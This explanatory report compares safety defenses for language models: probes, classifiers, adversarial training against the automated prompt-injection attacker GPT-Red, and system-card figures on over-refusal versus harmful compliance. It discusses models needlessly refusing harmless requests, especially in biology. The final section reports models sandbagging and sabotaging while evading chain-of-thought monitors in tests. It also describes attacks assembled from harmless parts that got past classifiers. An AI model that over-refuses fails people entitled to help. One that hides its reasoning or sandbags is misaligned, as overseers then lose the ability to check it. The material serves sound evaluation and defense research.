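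A probe that gives a new score at every token could easily raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word has little effect. Each training label also covers a whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that training wouldn't teach it to flag harmless openings.

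The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination works better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
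|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, so the extra computation that the exchange classifier required was temporary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar two-level cascade for Google's models, in which developers can adjust the added computation by changing how many exchanges go to the second level.

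One of the impossibility results for filters also doesn't apply to the probe. Ball and colleagues' theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model and whose designers can't look inside it. The probe is fast because it reuses the model's internal computation, so its designers need to look inside the model.

### How much the classifiers improved

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which would be a drop of 87%. But when they rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The rest must come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, retrained classifiers or a change in what users ask.

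The final system in the table had a lower rate of vulnerabilities than the two-stage cascade but refused more often (0.050% compared with 0.036%), so it isn't clearly a Pareto improvement in safety and refusals. It may be a stricter setting on much the same frontier, although it costs an eighth as much to run.

The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a count this low would occur less than 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, but between campaigns Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and used the classifiers to guard different versions of Claude.

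Bounty programs can also miss attacks. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A red-team result, like robust accuracy for an image classifier, is therefore an upper bound on robustness that a better attacker can lower.

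The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. A rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But because the classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon and most users never ask about anything related, the refusals probably fall mainly on people who work in chemistry or biology. The rate for them could be far higher. In tests on harmless scientific requests, the probe alone raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers did. The figures also leave out requests that Claude itself declines.

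### Training a model against an automated attacker

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers, much like the first stage of safe-completion training. Later training rewarded models for resisting attacks that people or other models had written. But these sets of attacks are small, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) warns that models quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

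GPT-Red is OpenAI's attempt to produce enough varied attacks. It is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection, which means planting instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. The instructions might be in a web page or an email that the model reads while working on a task. Training uses self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing:

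1. The training program chooses a task, a defender model, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender and submits one attack. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
3. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task.
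5. Training adjusts both models, and the cycle repeats.

This is adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues, except that a language model finds the attacks, replacing the step-by-step search for a harmful change to an image. The defender's reward discourages needless refusal because a defender that stops work at every suspicious sentence would fail its task even though it resists the attack.

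*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-Red system, reports that the system successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier competition, while human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026.

The reported failure rates for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the choice of attacks. OpenAI reports that the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. On the company's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the best OpenAI model from four months earlier. But MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded just under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6, compared with over 90% against GPT-5.

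The 0.05% rate is an average over all attempts, whereas a real attacker would reuse the attacks that work. Even at that rate, someone who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, its results against GPT-Red may overstate its resistance to other attackers.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can appear robust simply because it refuses more or does less. It tested GPT-5.6 on general abilities and on tasks designed to reveal over-refusal. OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for these tests. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so comparing releases doesn't isolate GPT-Red's effect. The results are consistent with a Pareto improvement but don't measure one.

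Gains against prompt injection don't automatically carry over to jailbreaks either. OpenAI labels each piece of text by source and trains its models to give a developer's or user's instructions priority over text from a web page. An attacker who controls only the web page can't easily forge these labels. But a jailbreak comes from the user, so it carries the same label as a harmless user's request and may have identical wording. Wallace and colleagues studied jailbreaks too, but the failure rates in OpenAI's announcement are for prompt injection.

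OpenAI's researchers also told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or develop over a conversation, and that people still find attacks it misses. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's other safeguards, and OpenAI responded to some of them by training its classifiers further. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

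Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run for language model safety. This computation is used during development, whereas a classifier uses more with every message. But OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers for future models, so it will have to repeat this work.

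### Defenses that buy safety with refusals

Many defenses that need less compute still reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing methods and one new one on the same three small models. The table shows six of the results for Llama3-8B. The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. These values are rough because the calculation counts every failed attack as a refusal.

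| Defense | Successful attacks | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.3 |
| NPO, which trains against harmful answers | 2.6% | 89.8% | 0.7 |
| RB, which adds constraints to CB | 5.46% | 75.96% | 0.9 |
| DPO, which trains on preferred answers | 5.2% | 55.9% | 1.5 |
| CB, which disrupts harmful internal states | 7.5% | 45.2% | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6% | 25.4% | 2.0 |

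The over-refusal rates are high because the test prompts are harmless requests chosen to look harmful, so these rates can't be compared with those on Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

RB makes the model more cautious but worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, since d′ falls from 1.3 to 0.9. DPO lets through slightly fewer attacks than RB and refuses 20 percentage points fewer harmless requests, so RB's level of safety doesn't require so many refusals. A developer who knew only RB's result might think the conflict between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests is much worse than it is.

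Zhang and colleagues' method produces fewer jailbreaks and fewer needless refusals than the undefended model. They found that models' internal representations of wrongly refused harmless prompts resemble those of malicious prompts. Training that pushes the model away from malicious content therefore affects these harmless prompts too. Their method gives less weight to the malicious examples that most resemble wrongly refused prompts. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, so that the model has more context when deciding whether to refuse.

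The improvement varies with the test and the model. On Llama3-8B, over-refusal fell from 65% to 39% on prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied examples for the method. It fell from 44% to 25% on a second set of prompts and rose by one percentage point on a third. On Mistral-7B, the method reduced successful attacks from 46% to 12% but raised over-refusal from 14% to 21%. On Qwen2.5-7B, both rates barely changed.

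### How safety fine-tuning produces needless refusals

A model trained to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones can still refuse some harmless ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the way training examples interact.

Each training example produces an update, a small change to the model's weights that makes the desired answer more likely. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, so the updates from harmful requests point in similar directions and reinforce one another. Updates from harmless requests are more varied, because the answers are. For a harmless request that looks risky, let

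m = log(probability of refusing) − log(probability of helping).

Write u_refuse and u_help for the updates that would make refusing or helping more likely on this request, and u_harm for the combined update from harmful requests. After a small step of size η along u_harm,

change in m ≈ η (u_refuse − u_help) · u_harm,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless request if u_harm is more similar to u_refuse than to u_help. Chen and colleagues measured these similarities in Llama-2-7B and found this pattern.

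An invented example with two weights shows the effect. Let u_harm = (1, 0), u_refuse = (0.8, 0.6) and u_help = (0.3, 0.9). A step along u_harm raises m by 0.5η. A step along u_help, which is meant to correct this, lowers m by only 0.12η, because part of it lies in the direction that favors refusal. Removing that part leaves the update (0, 0.9), which lowers m by 0.27η at the same step size.

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, makes this correction. It finds the ten main directions of the updates from harmful requests and removes them from the updates for harmless requests that look risky. It leaves the updates from harmful requests unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse, but those updates still cause some needless refusals. GOAL also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. In Llama-2-7B, these representations look distinct in the middle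 layers but increasingly overlap in later ones. This suggests that the model has the information to tell the requests apart but doesn't use it, which would make the resulting needless refusals an artifact of the training method.

Chen and colleagues compared GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, 100 of which were harmless requests that look risky. OR-Bench-Hard and OKTest contain harmless requests. GOAL's training examples included some from OR-Bench-Hard but none from OKTest. The other two columns give safety scores on harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

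| Model and training | OR-Bench-Hard, answered | OKTest, answered | JailbreakBench, safe | Four other safety tests, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 | 98.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, original | 20.0 | 72.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 | 94.0 | 97 | 99.8 |
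| Llama-2-13B, GOAL | 73.0 | 97.0 | 97 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 62.3 | 64.0 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1 | 74.7 | 96 | 97.7 |
| Gemma-7B, GOAL | 70.1 | 87.3 | 97 | 98.8 |

On all three models, GOAL answers more harmless requests than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and is at least as safe on both measures. On the two Llama models, however, most of the gain over the original comes from ordinary fine-tuning. A few hundred examples, including harmless requests that look risky, removed much of the over-refusal, so the original models had probably seen too few such requests.

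Ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma-7B safer but lowered the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests it answered from 62% to 58%, which is the problem GOAL is meant to solve. GOAL raised that share to 70% and made the model slightly safer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The safety scores come from fixed benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's red-teaming, where attackers could adjust to each system. The models are also small and several generations old. But the remedy needs little extra computation. On Llama-2-7B, it adjusts only 11 of the 32 layers, and the finished model needs no additional classifier.

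## Whether newer language models refuse less without becoming less safe

Experiments on small models can isolate the effect of one training method, but most people use large commercial models, which change in many ways between releases. The main record of their behavior is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. To judge whether a model refuses less without becoming less safe, readers need both its over-refusal rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests, and how often it complies with harmful ones.

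### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, which OpenAI calls a Pareto improvement. It also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer needless or judgmental warnings. An answer passes the safety test if its text and any actions the model takes comply with OpenAI's policies, so a safe partial answer counts as a success. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in deployment.

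The test conversations resemble difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because its earlier tests had become too easy. This favors any new model. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. If a developer tests both only on the prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 90%. The real effect must be much smaller, since models tend to fail on the same prompts, but it could make a new model look safer when it isn't.

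OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its fixed set of jailbreaks, where it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to do badly because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. Another test avoids the problem by using automated attackers that converse with whichever model they face and adjust their strategy to its answers. The model succeeds only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training. Resistance to instructions planted in web pages and other outside content also rose, from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts. The gain in safety therefore isn't limited to prompts chosen because they were difficult for older models.

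OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom other safeguards have flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, this extra caution mostly affects people likely to misuse the answers, so it can reduce harm with little additional over-refusal. Comparing models only at their default level of caution would miss that benefit.

### Claude models from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

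Anthropic's system cards give exact figures for two sets of single prompts, one harmful and one benign but on sensitive subjects. For the harmful set, Anthropic reports the share of prompts that got a harmless response, and the remainder is the rate of harmful compliance. That rate fell from 2.73% with Opus 4 to 1.24% with Opus 4.1, according to figures Anthropic reported in August 2025.

Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign prompts, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, although it gave harmful responses to only 0.22% of harmful prompts. Most of the benign prompts it refused concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking.

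The next table continues the record, with all figures in percentages. The April 2026 figures come from *Section 8* of an online summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, and the later ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are two releases of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same arrangement for their successors in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

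| Tests | Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| April 2026 (categories changed) | Opus 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 2.16 | 0.06 |
| July 2026 (routine updates) | Opus 4.8 | 2.54 | 0.35 |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 2.91 | 0.03 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.01 |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 3.35 | 0.59 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.66 | 0.09 |
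| September 2026 (routine updates) | Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0 |

No model in the table improves on an earlier model in its own line on both measures. Since Opus 4.6, newer models have mostly refused fewer benign prompts but given harmful responses more often, as one would expect if Anthropic had made them more permissive without much improving the underlying trade-off. The trade-off also looks unfavorable, since from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 over-refusal fell by 0.01 percentage points while harmful compliance rose by more than two points.

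Part of the rise since 2025 comes from changes to the tests. In April 2026, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, and newer models do badly on it. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these prompts and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. This gap accounts for nearly all of the overall difference between the two models. The same category accounts for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

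Many of these failures are also mild. Fable 5.1 tends to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use. Some health workers would give similar advice. A model that moves from bare refusals to careful partial answers can therefore score worse on this test without doing more harm, although Anthropic regards the added detail as undesirable.

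Fable 5.1 already scores 0% on the over-refusal test, so loosening it further couldn't improve that score and could only raise harmful compliance. Single prompts are also much easier than conversations. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single prompts related to suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. Anthropic reports no over-refusal rate for these conversations, so this test can't show whether safety and helpfulness improved together.

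Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same pattern in Opus 5.5, which appeared three weeks after Fable 5.1. The model rarely refuses benign prompts but gives slightly more harmful responses than Opus 5, again mainly about illegal substances.

### The same models with added instructions

The table above shows results for models without a system prompt, as a software developer might use them. Anthropic also tests them with the system prompt from its claude.ai website, which includes safety instructions, so each model has two data points. The percentages below are from the September 2026 card.

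| Model | Harmful compliance, no system prompt | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |

In all four models, the system prompt reduces harmful compliance and increases over-refusal. This is direct evidence of a trade-off within each model, since the weights stay the same. Fable 5.1 gives the cleanest comparison because it reasons before answering in both settings, while the figures for Opus 5 without a system prompt also include answers given without reasoning.

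The system prompt also changes which model looks better. Without it, as when a developer adds no instructions, Fable 5.1 has the highest harmful compliance of the four models. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on both measures. It also refuses fewer benign prompts there than Fable 5 at practically the same level of harmful compliance, which makes it close to a Pareto improvement on its predecessor for users of the website.

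Even these figures depend on when Anthropic measured them. Anthropic reported Fable 5's harmful compliance on claude.ai as 1.49% in the July card and 0.46% in the September card. It attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. The change of about one percentage point is larger than the difference between most models in the claude.ai column.

### Agents and cybersecurity

Harder tests show larger changes in both directions. A model working as an agent takes actions such as writing and running programs, and a request may be ordinary security work or an attempt at crime. Anthropic reports that in its programming tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 moved the opposite way. Of the models Anthropic compared, it helped with the largest share of permitted security tasks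 but refused the smallest share of malicious ones.

Anthropic's smallest models show a clear gain on both measures. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compares Haiku 5.5, which it released in October 2026, with Haiku 4.5 on 61 prohibited and 61 permitted cyber requests:

| Model | Prohibited requests refused | Permitted requests assisted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 88.7% | 1.6 |
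| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% | 3.3 |

The figure in the last column, which uses the earlier formula and counts every failure to assist as a refusal, doubles from the older model to the newer one, so the newer model is much better at telling prohibited requests from permitted ones. Anthropic ran each request ten times, but repeated runs of one request tend to agree, so the evidence amounts to about 11 more prohibited requests refused and six more permitted ones answered, but the gain is too large to dismiss. It also extends to a test in which the model controls a computer, where Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful tasks and Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9%.

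An easy benchmark would have revealed little about the same two models. In a test on elections, Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate questions (0.33%), while Haiku 4.5 refused none.

### The classifiers around Fable and Opus

Anthropic uses classifiers separate from the model to block some cybersecurity requests, and it has changed the rules for what they block as well as the technology. Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests to search source code for weaknesses. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow these requests but still block searches of compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Programmers need to find flaws in their own source code, but attackers often have only the compiled version.

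Opus 5's classifiers block far fewer legitimate searches for weaknesses than Fable 5's did, and they catch nearly as many harmful requests. Some of the reduction comes directly from the revised policy, which allows requests that the old one prohibited. But the classifiers also interfere less with work that was never prohibited, such as repairing known flaws, and Anthropic says the revised policy made this possible too.

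The new rule still applies in Fable 5.1, whose classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test and interfered with much less defensive programming than Fable 5's. The two systems were about equally robust against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point after a failure. On these measures, Fable 5.1 is a Pareto improvement on Fable 5, though the rule change accounts for part of the gain.

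Compared with Opus 5, however, Fable 5.1 blocks more harmless defensive work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at attacking computer systems, so a missed attack could do more damage. A developer that reasons this way may block more requests as its models become more capable, even while its classifiers improve. Anthropic made the same choice for Opus 5.5 and calls it temporary.

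False alarms now inconvenience users less than they used to. On most interfaces, Anthropic passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so a user with a legitimate need still gets an answer. The number of blocked requests doesn't reflect this change.

The classifiers can also trade off against openness. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an apology from Anthropic for safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic had hidden the safeguards because it could then target them more narrowly, with very few false alarms. It later made them visible and warned that visible safeguards would be easier to evade, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

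External testers found no jailbreak that worked on every task for Fable 5.1, but they did find that attacks could be assembled from harmless parts, the problem Glukhov and colleagues describe. Testers from the security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the system. In ten sessions, they split an attack into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as repairing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, and in each of the four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Stricter classifiers could block such requests only by refusing ordinary programming help.

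### What an audit of open-weight models found

Al Hasan and Biswas, working outside the companies, tested 21 models with publicly downloadable weights. They found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032, where −1 would mean that one rate always falls in proportion to the other's rise) and concluded that the two failures are effectively independent.

A correlation across models can't show whether any one model faces a trade-off, because models differ in quality as well as caution. A more cautious model refuses more and complies less, which pushes the correlation below zero. A better model does less of both, which pushes it above zero. In this invented example, the two effects cancel:

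| Model and setting | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, cautious | 4% | 1% |
| Strong model, relaxed | 1% | 4% |
| Weak model, cautious | 7% | 4% |
| Weak model, relaxed | 4% | 7% |

The correlation across the four rows is exactly zero, yet each model can reduce one failure by three points only by increasing the other by three. The audit does show that models of similar size can differ greatly in quality. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B has 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance. Airavata-7B, a model from India, has 40.70% and 11.70%, so its high refusal rate doesn't make it safe.

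Airavata is also the main reason the full results show almost no correlation. Across all 22 models, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.02, but without Airavata it is about −0.38. With so few models, a correlation that strong would still arise by chance about one time in eleven, but it points towards a trade-off and makes the claim of independence look fragile.

Successive models from one developer are more informative, although Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behavior stays fairly stable within each family. They give the example of Llama, Meta's family of models, whose over-refusal rose from 6.62% to 8.61% between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Those figures come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. The full results, in percent, look less stable:

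| Model | ToxiGen, over-refusal | OR-Bench, over-refusal | OR-Bench, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62 | 10.38 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08 | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61 | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 0.26 | 4.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24 | 0.85 | 4.30 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67 | 2.91 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Llama models' rate of refusing harmless prompts more than doubled on ToxiGen before falling again, but on OR-Bench it fell by about two thirds from Llama-2 to Llama-3.1. Whether the family became more or less prone to refuse therefore depends on the benchmark. The largest Llama model refuses almost no harmless OR-Bench prompts, but it complies with more of the harmful ones than the three smaller models do. This looks like a general drop in refusals, and it shows that size alone doesn't remove the trade-off.

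Alibaba's Qwen models did better. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, while over-refusal stayed about the same. This is a Pareto improvement at the same model size, measured by researchers who didn't build the models. The cause could be better training methods or more and better data.

Al Hasan and Biswas also tested how much the results depend on the grader. Two language models graded every response, and their scores correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but weakly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one grader and 1.12% under the other. The scores differed most on partial help and answers with warnings, which newer models are likely to produce more often.

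One of the researchers then checked 50 responses on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. Because the judges gave different labels, those counts can't total more than 50, so at least one count or the description of the sample must be wrong. The check therefore doesn't settle which judge is more reliable.

Averages can hide failures for particular groups too. Llama-3.1-8B refuses 16.32% of benign ToxiGen prompts that mention Jewish people, almost twice its average. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata's harmful compliance rate is highest on prompts about people with mental disabilities, at 8.99% against an average of 4.22%. A model could improve on both overall rates while becoming worse for one of these groups.

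### Refusals in biology

Models refuse scientists who ask about pathogens much more often than the system cards suggest. *RefusalBench*, a set of tests from May 2026, contains 141 biology prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group describes similar work at three levels of risk: benign, borderline and dual-use. Another 15 prompts are dangerous enough that a model should refuse them. Across 19 models, the refusal rate on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

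The benchmark's main score is Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign ones. It equals one minus the sum of the two failure rates, so the overlap between harmful and harmless requests sets an upper limit on it. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models, in percent, from the public leaderboard:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
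|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 54 | 82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 92 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 91 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 96 | 100 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | 93 | 100 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 52 | 88 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91 | 97 | 95 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Every model in the table except Llama refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but they refused anywhere from 3% to 91% of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts slightly more often than borderline ones, so its refusals evidently weren't closely related to risk. Grok's result shows that a model can refuse the dangerous prompts without refusing many of the benign ones.

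Other developers might still make their models less safe by matching Grok's refusal rate. The fifteen dangerous prompts test whether a model recognizes an openly dangerous request, but safeguards against biological weapons also have to withstand people who disguise what they want. Refusing with a wide safety margin might help protect against such attacks, but *RefusalBench* doesn't measure this. The leaderboard also ranks models higher for refusing more dual-use prompts, although a legitimate laboratory may need those answers.

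Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.6. It didn't refuse more of the dangerous or dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused nearly all of them. Opus 4.8 refused fewer benign prompts than Opus 4.7 but still more than Opus 4.6. Its score is less certain, though, because the benchmark's operators had to replace two of the three judging models before they tested it.

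Anthropic's own figures moved the other way, with over-refusal in its general tests falling from 0.71% with Opus 4.6 to 0.35% with Opus 4.8. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because Anthropic averages over 16 policy areas and removes the additional safeguards it applies in normal use, while *RefusalBench* covers only biology and tests the service customers use. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so the researchers attribute them mainly to the route used to access the models and less to case-by-case reasoning by the models. If they are right, a developer can truthfully report that a model refuses less even though people who work on sensitive subjects get more refusals from the service.

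In a test for partial answers, half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged help with dual-use prompts. A score that classes every response as either an answer or a refusal can't distinguish safe general guidance from a dangerous answer that opens with a warning.

### Who grades, and what else changed

Developers choose the prompts, write the policies and usually have their own models grade the answers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects to the growing role of Claude models in evaluating Claude. He also argues that when a model passes every test for a property, either it has the property or the tests are too easy. In the same card, Anthropic responded to the problem of easy tests with experimental, harder sets of harmful and benign prompts.

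Self-grading doesn't necessarily bias results in a new model's favor. Anthropic reports in its cards that harmful compliance rose, and its graders counted some well-meant health advice as harmful. The larger problem is that outsiders can't repeat the tests or apply a different standard. Al Hasan and Biswas's judges disagreed enough to show that a different standard could change the measured rate of harmful compliance tenfold.

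Policies can also change between releases, as OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior did between o3 and GPT-5. Both scores can then improve without any change in what the model can distinguish. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because policies, graders and test prompts change, and it retests older models for each card. Retesting under the current rules solves much of this problem but still favors the model trained under those rules.

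Even a sound comparison between generations can't show what caused an improvement. OpenAI says that it changed the mix of data in Astra's initial training, how it graded the later training, and its training against attacks. Astra is also more capable in general. The gains could come from better methods, more suitable data or more computation. They would be expected whether trade-offs come from immature methods or from limited resources. Only a controlled comparison, like Yuan and colleagues' test of safe completions, could distinguish these explanations.

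### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Whether a model is a Pareto improvement depends on which goals the developer counts. Astra reasons in a written chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI uses other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

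OpenAI tested this mainly by instructing Astra to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

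Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI reports the loss in ease of monitoring alongside the gains in safety and helpfulness but doesn't claim that one caused the other, and comparing two models that differ in so many ways couldn't establish a cause. If ease of monitoring counts as a goal, Astra is better than Sol on the two rates in OpenAI's chart but isn't a Pareto improvement overall. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch rare misbehavior would have to weigh those gains against a weaker check.
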